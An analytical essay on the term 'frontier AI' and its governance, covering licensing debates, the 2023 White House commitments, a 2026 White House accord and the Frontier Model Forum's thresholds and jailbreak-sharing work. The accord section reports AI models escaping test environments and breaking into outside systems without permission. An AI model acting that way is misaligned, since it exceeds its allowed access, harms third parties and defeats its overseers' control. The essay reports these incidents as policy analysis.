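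In their January 2024 article, Anderljung and Korinek described frontier models as both at the limit of capability and possibly dangerous. They also wrote that the July paper had "introduced the term", which overstates the paper's role, because Anthropic and Shevlane and colleagues had used it in spring 2023. The British government chose wording based on the state of the art for its summit.

### The argument over licences

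OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft had both called for licensing before the paper appeared. In May, Microsoft asked for licences covering powerful models and the data centres that train and run them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). In Senate testimony that September, Smith (2023), Microsoft's president, supported a licensing scheme proposed by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Critics pointed out that the companies asking for licensing were also the most likely to obtain licences.

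*Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, that governments could abuse their control over who gets one, and that regulators who depend on companies for expertise could come to favour them. Its suggested remedies included help with smaller developers' compliance costs, waiting periods before officials move between government and industry, and more advice from academics and civil society. These are sensible measures against ordinary regulatory capture, but they don't do much about the power a licensed company would have if its model were as powerful as the paper warned it could be.

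Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI research group fast.ai, focused on that omission. He had seen the paper before publication and looked for weaknesses in it, and he was thanked for his feedback. Four days after the paper appeared, Howard (2023) replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, arguing that nobody can make a general-purpose tool incapable of harm, any more than one can make a pen that won't write a blackmail note. He concluded that a regulator who demands safe models will end up limiting the public to a restricted service, while the developer's staff keep the full model. He warned that if AI becomes extremely powerful, those few people could become more powerful than any state, and everyone else will have a strong reason to steal the model or train their own.

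Howard also doubted that governments could enforce limits on training. The chips used for AI also run computer games, and volunteers could pool their home machines, so effective enforcement might require surveillance of personal computers. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses, hold those responsible liable, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

Howard's point about concentrated power is good, and the paper doesn't have a good answer to it. He is less convincing when he says that developing a model can't be harmful because models do harm only when someone uses them. A stored pathogen also harms nobody until it escapes or someone releases it, yet few people object to rules about storing it. Liability works best when a court can find the people responsible and they can pay, which may not be true of a terrorist or a foreign intelligence service.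 Howard himself expected thieves to get the models, which seems to be a reason to secure them before anyone uses them.

Other critics thought licences wouldn't work for long. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an AI as Normal Technology essay that Howard drew on. They noted that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. By their estimate, Falcon, then one of the best open language models, would have cost less than $1 million to train. Licences might delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few years, after which too many people could afford it. They also worried that if thousands of products depended on a few licensed models, one security flaw could affect them all.

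Tom Wheeler, who had overseen more than three million radio licences as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, compared openly available models to pirate radio. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalled shutting down a station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. In his experience, licences had come to protect mainly the businesses that held them. He supported the other two parts of Altman's proposal, safety standards and a new agency, but wanted them to apply to everyone offering AI.

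### What depends on expensive training

The paper listed the high cost of training frontier models among its assumptions. It acknowledged that if millions of people could build these models, governments might do better to regulate how they are used and strengthen society's defences.

The first two problems don't depend on training being expensive. A model that is cheap to train can also have capabilities its developer didn't expect, and its safeguards can also fail. Proliferation gets worse as training gets cheaper. The remedies do depend on expensive training, because a regulator can inspect a handful of large companies but not thousands of small groups, and a compute threshold exempts small developers only as long as dangerous models need a lot of compute. Falling costs would therefore make the problems the paper describes more pressing and its main solution less effective.

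The most capable models were becoming more expensive to train, while matching any given older model was becoming much cheaper. *Certified Safe*, a detailed licensing proposal from the following year, put the largest training investment at $600,000 in 2017 and the cost of the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024. Under a state-of-the-art definition, the rising cost matters more and the regulated group stays small. A danger-based definition also has to account for the falling cost, because a dangerous capability remains dangerous after it becomes cheap. A delay of a few years before then could still be useful if governments used it to prepare, for instance by making DNA suppliers screen their orders.

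### How it looks in 2026

Of the paper's ideas, the one that has aged worst is that a large amount of compute identifies the models to worry about. The appendix suggested that a blanket exemption below 10^26 operations might be a suitable starting point. *Certified Safe* (2024) reported that no existing model had reached that figure. According to Anthropic in December 2026, most of the models it had released that year were below it, so they would still have qualified for the exemption. The AI researcher François Chollet had predicted something like this in a comment reproduced by Willison (2023). He compared compute limits to a cap on the number of transistors in electronics and said they wouldn't "age well".

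The July 2023 paper suggested a threshold that fell over time to address part of this difficulty. It also described how much a model can gain from tools and better prompting after training. Regulators focused more on the size of the training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that nearly every major frontier AI regulation, in force or in draft, relied heavily on the belief that progress came mainly from ever larger pretraining runs, and that recent events had undermined this belief.

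Licensing also proved harder to design than comparisons with medicines suggested. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether the approval process American regulators use for drugs would suit frontier models. They found several poor fits, including that the regulated product is hard to define and that nobody can assign a probability to some of the risks. *Certified Safe* was more hopeful. It proposed a scheme modelled on aircraft certification, in which a regulator gives permission before training and again before release, but acknowledged that a company might secretly use an uncertified model internally.

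The choice between regulating models and regulating uses remains open. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found serious objections to both, and noted that rules about uses can be just as burdensome as rules about models, and often more so. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, judged rules for applications broadly feasible within a country, but saw structural obstacles to controlling development at the global frontier.

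Visibility requirements advanced faster than licensing. In October 2023 the White House ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the appendix's example figure. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek welcomed the order but pointed out that if a report revealed that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the government would have no clear legal power to stop it.

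## Company pledges at the White House, 2023 and 2026

On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden hosted seven AI companies at the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. Fifteen days earlier, OpenAI had posted the white paper that made danger part of the definition of frontier AI. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies signed a much shorter text about frontier models. Neither text sets its own legal penalty for breaking it, so the effect of each depends largely on exactly what the companies promised and whether outsiders can check that they comply.

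### The commitments of July 2023

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the promises. Where a commitment mentions particular models, a scope clause near the beginning limits it to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". This excluded every model released by then, and the clause lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples. Five of the eight commitments refer back to this scope.

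| Commitment | Does the scope clause limit it? | What it includes on bias or privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | Yes | Bias and discrimination are among the risks to look for |
| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | No | Nothing specific |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights (a model's parameters) from theft | Yes | Nothing specific |
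| 4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | Yes | Nothing specific |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | Yes | Nothing specific |
| 6. Publish reports on what models can and can't do | Yes | Effects on fairness and bias |
| 7. Give priority to research on risks to society | No | Bias, discrimination and privacy |
| 8. Build frontier AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer | No | Nothing specific |

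The testing promise is the most detailed. Companies agreed to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyber-attacks, what a model can do when it has tools or controls physical equipment, and whether it can copy itself. Sam Altman had proposed to the Senate in May that models be tested for self-copying. The third commitment was to give only staff who need it access to the weights, and to watch for insiders who might steal them.

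The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the pledges would apply only to the next generation of generative models. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, this meant they didn't cover a new model that was only as capable as GPT-4, and probably didn't cover narrow systems at all. Two CNAS staff members had worked on the July white paper, and the think tank agreed that the strongest models were an important group to regulate, but it thought narrow systems would need rules as well.

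The scope clause is a state-of-the-art definition that covers only models better than all others, regardless of how dangerous they are. It is narrower than the definition Shevlane and colleagues had offered in May, which included models that came close to the best. The clause doesn't explain how to compare models "overall", so a company whose new model was better than GPT-4 at programming but worse at chemistry could have argued that the model was covered or that it wasn't.

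"Current" is also ambiguous. If it means current as of July 2023, as the list of examples suggests, the standard stays fixed, so the pledge grows stronger over time and after a few years covers nearly every serious new model. If the standard moves with the industry, the pledge covers only models that set a new record, and a company in second place has almost no obligations for its releases. The first reading seems more natural.

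Taken literally, the pledges did not commit any company to protecting GPT-4's unpublished weights from theft, because GPT-4 was out of scope. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to protect them anyway.

None of these limits appear in the press material. The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), has no scope clause and describes the companies as promising to test "their AI systems" before release. It also uses "advanced AI systems" where the eighth commitment uses "frontier AI systems", perhaps because officials didn't expect the public to know the word "frontier" in this sense.

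### Bias, privacy and the systems already in use

The scope clause matters most for the AI ethics agenda. Three of the commitments mention bias, but the promises to test for it and report on it apply only to models beyond the frontier. A hiring tool built on GPT-4 fell outside both. Only the seventh commitment covered it, with a promise of research on bias and privacy and a general undertaking to advance privacy and protect children. The fact sheet made this sound like a larger commitment, saying the companies were committed to "rolling out AI that mitigates" such dangers.

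The administration also had plans for systems already in use. The fact sheet lists the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, an executive order that told federal agencies to root out bias in their technology, and draft guidance on the government's own use of AI. It also mentions Vice President Kamala Harris's meeting with civil rights, labour and consumer leaders earlier that month. So in July 2023 officials added a frontier agenda to an ethics agenda they were still pursuing, although the weakest promises in the pledges were about existing systems.

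Officials presented the commitments as temporary. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, and the White House wrote that managing the risks of AI would require new laws and enforcement. Within a week, four of the companies announced the Frontier Model Forum, in line with their promise to set up or join a body for sharing standards. Biden followed with an executive order on AI in October.

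### How Anthropic and OpenAI used the word that year

Anthropic and OpenAI both used "frontier" prominently in the months after the announcement, but with slightly different meanings. On 25 July Anthropic called for frontier developers to secure their models far better than ordinary commercial products. It wanted sensitive actions to require approval from two people, and it suggested that governments treat the most advanced AI companies somewhat like critical infrastructure.

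The next day Anthropic reported on what it called frontier threats. Over six months it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tried to get harmful biological information out of its model. They found that current frontier models could sometimes give accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. In most areas this didn't happen often, but larger models were better at it. Anthropic judged that the extra help models gave an attacker was probably small so far but growing fairly fast.

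That report used "frontier" for models that already existed. OpenAI used the word for future models on 26 October, when it announced a "Preparedness" team led by Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It described frontier models as ones that would exceed the most advanced models of the day, which is close to the scope clause. The team was to track four kinds of risk: persuasion tailored to individuals, cyber-attack, weapons of mass destruction, and models that copy and adapt themselves. The list did not include bias or privacy, which OpenAI had covered in its promises three months before.

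### Whether the companies kept their promises

On the day of the July announcement, Fortune (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Academics, campaigners and journalists did much of the public checking, and they had to rely mainly on what the companies chose to disclose.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. The average was 54% in the conference paper and 52% in another version of the study. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

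These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A company that had excellent security but never discussed it would score zero for protecting its weights, so the 17% doesn't show how easily someone could steal them. Companies have good reason to withhold some details that could help attackers. But disclosing whether they restrict access to the weights or whether outsiders have tested their defences would help attackers very little, and most companies didn't disclose enough to score any points.

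The scope clause makes any such grade harder to interpret. Strictly speaking, a signatory that hadn't released a model stronger than GPT-4 wasn't required to test or report on any model. A low score could therefore mean that a company had broken a promise, hadn't disclosed what it had done, or had never been subject to the promise.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, wrote directly to companies that had signed the commitments. In December 2024, it asked Amazon for a statement on its progress within about four weeks (Brennan Center, 2025). Replies can reveal things that a search of public documents would miss, but companies are not required to reply, and those that do are describing their own work.

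### The accord of September 2026

By the time of the second pledge, AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems without anyone telling them to. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. One of OpenAI's involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that incident set off the new push for safety. Several company heads had also called for slower frontier development.

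On 29 September Trump met industry leaders at the White House and signed an accord with six of them. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had made the original commitments in July 2023, and Nvidia had joined that September. Microsoft and Amazon, also among the first seven, attended but didn't sign, according to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

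Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the pledge. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner the week before, citing one unnamed source. If the account is right, Zuckerberg chose the wording of a pledge that his own company made.

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up "four layers of controls and audits". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) contains most of the text:

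1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
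4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk controls in a similar way. The main difference is that a government supervisor can also inspect and punish a bank, while the accord has no such supervisor.

### One document with two names, and a new word for AI

Trump published this text as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Other accounts call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", including *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The two names almost certainly refer to the same document. News reports under both names describe the same six companies, the same meeting, the same four layers and the same closing remark that it may make sense to turn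 the measures into law. None of them mentions a second agreement.

The first name follows an executive order Trump signed that day, directing federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also called on Congress to write the new term into law. AI safety researchers have usually reserved "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, explained that in this case the term just meant AI.

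The new usage of "super intelligence" covers even a spam filter, so the word in the title does not single out the strongest models. The accord relies on "frontier" for that. But the long extracts that Webindia123 printed do not define a frontier model. They include no compute threshold, no test of capability or danger, and no list of models like the one in the 2023 scope clause. Each company seems free to decide which of its own models count.

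### From promises to dates

The September text gave no deadlines. In early October, Trump announced a task force to work on AI, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). By mid-October, the task force was telling companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed with the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee that will review compliance.

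The dates make it much easier to see whether the companies have begun, but they don't commit anyone to a result. The promises are all still voluntary, and Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies can also hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards those auditors will presumably use, which is a slightly strange order. Each company sets its own standards, so two companies could pass very different tests.

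### The argument over self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into the models because they are so complex. He expected the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to deal with people who misused them. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public about their products.

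Complexity is a good reason for a developer's own engineers to build and run the tests, but a much weaker reason to let the developer judge the results. The signatories also seem to believe that outsiders can examine a model, since the third layer depends on outsiders doing so.

Speed is a better argument for voluntary pledges. People interviewed for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, considered the 2023 commitments a good first step. Companies could adopt them faster than legislators could pass a law, and policymakers could see how a prototype policy worked before deciding whether to require it. Londono likewise called the 2026 text a positive step in many ways, but found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

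Huang gave a commercial reason to expect companies to behave well: "Safety is how trust is earned." This is plausible for harms that customers notice, such as a model deleting their files, but less so for harms to strangers, such as a model under test breaking into someone else's servers. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, similarly argued to NPR that the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions, and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

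The strongest evidence against relying on internal controls came on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI had staff who could see the problem but no one who could make the executives act on their warnings. An internal team like the one in the second layer wouldn't fix that if the same executives could overrule it. The board committee might, if it hears from the team directly and is willing to delay a product.

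People at the White House also disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei stressed that it was only a start, and Zuckerberg also called it a start. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that he considered the work finished. Trump still opposed federal legislation, so the sentence about future laws committed him to very little. By contrast, the administration that received the companies' promises in 2023 said it wanted to replace them with binding rules.

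### What changed in three years

The 2026 accord applies to models earlier in their development than the 2023 commitments did. In 2023, the duties to test and report arose mainly when a company released a new model to the public. The accord also covers training, which matters because the incidents that prompted it happened during testing. It has no exemption for models already on the market. However, the accord gives no test for what counts as "frontier", so outsiders would find it hard to argue that a company had wrongly left a model out. The 2023 text named the models it excluded, so outsiders could at least argue about whether a new model was more powerful than those.

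The published extracts of the 2026 accord list fewer harms than the 2023 commitments. Both texts name cyber-attack and biological and chemical threats, but the extracts don't mention bias, privacy, children or AI-generated media. The phrase "areas like" leaves the list open, so a company could still include them. The change of president is at least as likely to explain the shorter list as the word "frontier", since the 2023 commitments used the same word and included all of these concerns. On cyber risk, the companies promised in 2023 to examine how a model might help a person attack a computer system, while in 2026 they promised to stop their models from carrying out such attacks themselves.

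Verification has improved because an outside auditor with access to a company's controls could find out far more than Wang and colleagues could from public documents. It may also have worsened, because under the accord the auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and the extracts contain no promise to publish them. The 2023 signatories promised public reports on their major new models, and researchers could grade those that appeared. In 2027 outsiders should be able to find out whether each of the six companies has hired an auditor, but they may have no way of learning what the auditor found.

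## The Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July 2023, five days after the first White House pledges, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of frontier models. The founders had to decide which companies counted as frontier developers. The Forum's staff later turned vague discussion of dangerous capabilities into a set of tests and procedures. The Forum mostly produces definitions, research grants and technical reports.

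### Who could join

In a joint announcement, Anthropic (2023) and the other founders gave the Forum four aims:

- to advance safety research, including independent and standardised tests of what models can do;
- to identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models;
- to share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies;
- to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber-attack.

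An organisation could join if it developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to their safety, and was willing to contribute to the Forum's work. The founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model, because even the most capable one can't exceed its own capabilities. If "existing" means "already released", an unreleased model could qualify, but only until its release. Members had to deploy frontier models as well as develop them, so no company, including the founders, could qualify for membership under either reading.

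The founders presumably meant the next generation of models, much as the White House had in its scope clause that week. That clause limited the companies' promises to particular models, whereas the Forum's definition imposed no duties and was used only to decide who could join. In practice, a "frontier" company was one that the existing members thought capable of building the next leading model.

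By September 2024 the Forum had a better definition of a frontier model. For membership purposes, its *Our mission* page defines one as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests for high-risk capabilities. In December 2026, for example, a model qualifies if it outperforms every model that was in wide use by December 2025, even if several newer models are better. The Forum deliberately made the definition broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute.

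This version still defines frontier models relative to the state of the art, but it gives outsiders a date and a basis for comparison. It has the slightly odd effect that more models qualify when the field moves faster, because last year's best model becomes easier to beat.

The Forum's other membership conditions have mostly become more demanding. According to its 2025 *Membership* page, the Forum required companies to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. Companies also had to show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, and to commit funding for at least three years. The Forum relaxed one condition by accepting companies able to either develop or deploy frontier models at scale, whereas the founders had required both.

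### Members, money and the AI Safety Fund

Chris Meserole became the Forum's first executive director in October 2023. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, bringing the membership to six. The Forum had the same six members in June 2026, when Meserole testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Elon Musk's xAI, which signed the White House accord on frontier models a few months later, was not a member, though it may not have wanted to join.

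The founders had promised an advisory board of people with diverse backgrounds "over the coming months". More than a year later, an earlier version of the Forum's *Our mission* page still described this board in the future tense, with members from academia and civil society. The 2026 version no longer mentions it. A separate board, with one person from each member company, oversees the Forum. When the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) came out, four of the six board members had titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs.

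Members' fees fund the Forum, which had operating revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The four founding companies set up a separate $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund's first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. A second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

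One grant helped the research group SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, many with original photographs and microscope images, cover practical problems in working with viruses. A high score suggests that a model could help someone whose experiment has gone wrong, and such troubleshooting advice is harder to look up than textbook knowledge. The test is available to government agencies and academics as well as to the companies.

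This is useful research, but the amounts are small. The entire fund is less than an eighth of what it cost to train one of the most capable models in 2024. The fund is also less independent than it was. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed it at first, which put some distance between the researchers and the companies whose models they might criticise. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, which is the companies' own association, took over awarding the grants for testing their models.

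### What the reports added to the term

The Forum's early papers explained basic practices, beginning with a brief on red-teaming in October 2023 and one on measuring training compute in May 2024. Its later reports tied "frontier AI" to evaluations, thresholds and safety frameworks. An evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous capability. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the developer must act. A safety framework is the published policy that sets out the evaluations, the thresholds and the developer's response.

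The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains how member companies decide which risks belong in such a policy. It picks out risks with four features:

1. **Heightened marginal risk.** The model makes the harm more likely than existing tools such as search engines do.
2. **Severity and scale.** Many people could suffer severe harm, or the economic damage could reach tens of billions of dollars. Developers have no standard figure.
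3. **Credibility.** There is a believable path from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
4. **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could be instantaneous or impossible to undo, so the developer may get no useful warning.

The first feature closely matches the July 2023 white paper's idea of danger. The Forum therefore uses the word "frontier" both for the state of the art, which determines which companies it admits, and for danger, which determines what it works on.

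The fourth feature leaves out much of what AI ethics researchers study. A biased hiring model can harm many people, but the harm builds up gradually and an employer can stop using the model. The Forum noted that many developers have broader risk policies for such harms, and it didn't call the harms unimportant. It also argued that extreme risks suit common technical standards because countries generally agree that they are risks, while culture might affect how people see other problems with AI. That is a fair reason to treat the two separately, but not to give either one more attention.

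Companies use threat modelling, a method from cybersecurity and national security, to find risks with these features. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyber-attack that causes a financial crash, and work backwards to what a model might contribute. They can also start with something a model does well and ask how a person might misuse it. Either way, they try to produce a scenario that specifies who the attacker is, which tasks the attacker needs help with and which other tools are necessary. Expert surveys, forecasts and simulated crises help fill in the details.

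The companies had come to agree loosely on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber-attacks; and autonomous behaviour, which includes models acting against human intentions or rapidly improving themselves. The Forum could say only that every member covered at least two of the three areas.

Two thresholds apply in sequence. Suppose a company finds that its new model can guide someone with little training through making a known chemical weapon. The model has crossed an "enabling capability threshold", meaning that it could enable extreme harm if the company released it with no further safeguards. The company adds safeguards and checks how well they work. It then uses an "acceptable deployment threshold" to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release, and a similar threshold to decide whether it is low enough for further training. If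 the risk is too high, the company should hold the model back or restrict it.

Companies disagree about what to compare the remaining risk with. Some use a static baseline, which is a fixed standard such as the level of risk at a particular date. Others use a marginal baseline and consider how much their model adds to the existing risk. If a rival has already released a model with weak safeguards that gives the same help with chemical weapons, a second such model adds little risk, so a company could release it under a marginal baseline but not under a static one.

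The Forum warned that a static baseline can hold back a careful company while less careful ones carry on, and that a marginal baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which each release raises the level against which companies judge the next one. The total risk could then become very large without any company crossing its own threshold. The Forum left the question open and suggested that more consistent practice across the industry might help.

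This is probably the most important problem in the report, because a company at the frontier nearly always has a close rival. No company can solve it alone. Technical terms aren't enough to settle it either, since no test can show how much risk is acceptable. The Forum acknowledged that such trade-offs need public discussion. It also acknowledged that estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative, whereas nuclear engineers can often calculate probabilities from past component failures.

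The report surveyed members' existing practices, so it didn't call for stricter ones. But its vocabulary has started to enter formal standards. Meserole told Congress that work was under way to standardise safety frameworks, and cited a project at INCITS, an American information technology standards committee, on managing the "unique risks" of frontier AI.

### Sharing threats, and the limits of antitrust law

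The founders had promised secure ways for companies and governments to exchange information about risks. The first result came twenty months later, on 28 March 2025, in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All six members signed. They agreed to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards;
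- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as a new ability to help with weapons or cyber-attacks.

Only members could take part in the agreement, so it did not yet provide the exchange with governments, though some companies had separate arrangements with the US government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety protocols, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies. The update gave no figures, such as the number of flaws members had repaired, and no example of an attack that the exchange had prevented.

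Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, seems to have shaped this work. The Forum spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers defining what members could share and setting up legal protections. It described the result as narrow in scope and later stressed that its procedures ensured antitrust compliance. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, which suggests some uncertainty remained.

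Antitrust law helps to explain which agreements come easily, though none of this shows that it stopped any particular one. When one company warns another about a jailbreak, customers lose nothing. If six competitors jointly promised not to release models above a certain threshold, they would be limiting what they sell, and a court might well scrutinize the agreement. A shared static baseline for risk could come close to such a promise. Antitrust law may be one reason the Forum's reports describe thresholds but leave each company to set its own, although the members' disagreements would be enough to explain this.

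The Forum's latest project is a common scale for rating jailbreaks, though it sets no common rule for companies to follow. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, published by late November 2026, describes a framework that combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Companies can use the ratings to fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. The Forum still has to test whether different people give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December. The announcement quotes executives from five members praising the framework, but it does not quote anyone from Meta.

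### Whether the Forum is a lobby

On the day of the launch, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, suggested that the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told him that any attempt by an organisation to influence policy can count as lobbying. Fagan expected lawmakers to be cautious about the Forum but to use it anyway, because the companies would always know more about their models than regulators did. He thought policymakers were responsible for preventing undue influence.

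The Forum says it "does not engage in lobbying". This is its own choice, because it is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations, which are allowed to lobby. Its record gives the claim some support. A few million dollars a year is not much for a lobby of companies this size, and programmes accounted for more than half of the Forum's spending in both years. Its *Publications* page listed four public comments by October 2025. All four answered federal requests for views on subjects such as testing standards and the White House's AI Action Plan, and none took a position on a bill.

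In his testimony, Meserole wrote that he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures", but he then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information rather than create new ones, and to clarify antitrust rules. He also argued that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would fail without action against "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one at industrial scale and against its owner's terms. He had a good security reason, because the copy gains the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards, but the Forum's members also have a commercial reason to want the copying stopped.

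American disclosure law doesn't treat testimony to a committee, or answers to public requests for comment, as lobbying. The Forum's description of itself can therefore be legally accurate even though it does try to influence policy in Fagan's broader sense. A ban on lobbying by the Forum barely limits its members, since each of them can lobby for itself. The Forum's influence on vocabulary is probably more important. Officials who need to know what a frontier risk or a reasonable threshold is will find detailed answers in the Forum's reports, and those answers start from what the companies already do.

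### Plans for a body with more power

Three of the Forum's four founders now want a stronger body. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 but haven't explained how it would enforce its standards.

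The model is FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the three companies had originally wanted federal oversight too. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. A Chinese account of reporting by The Information, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributed the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

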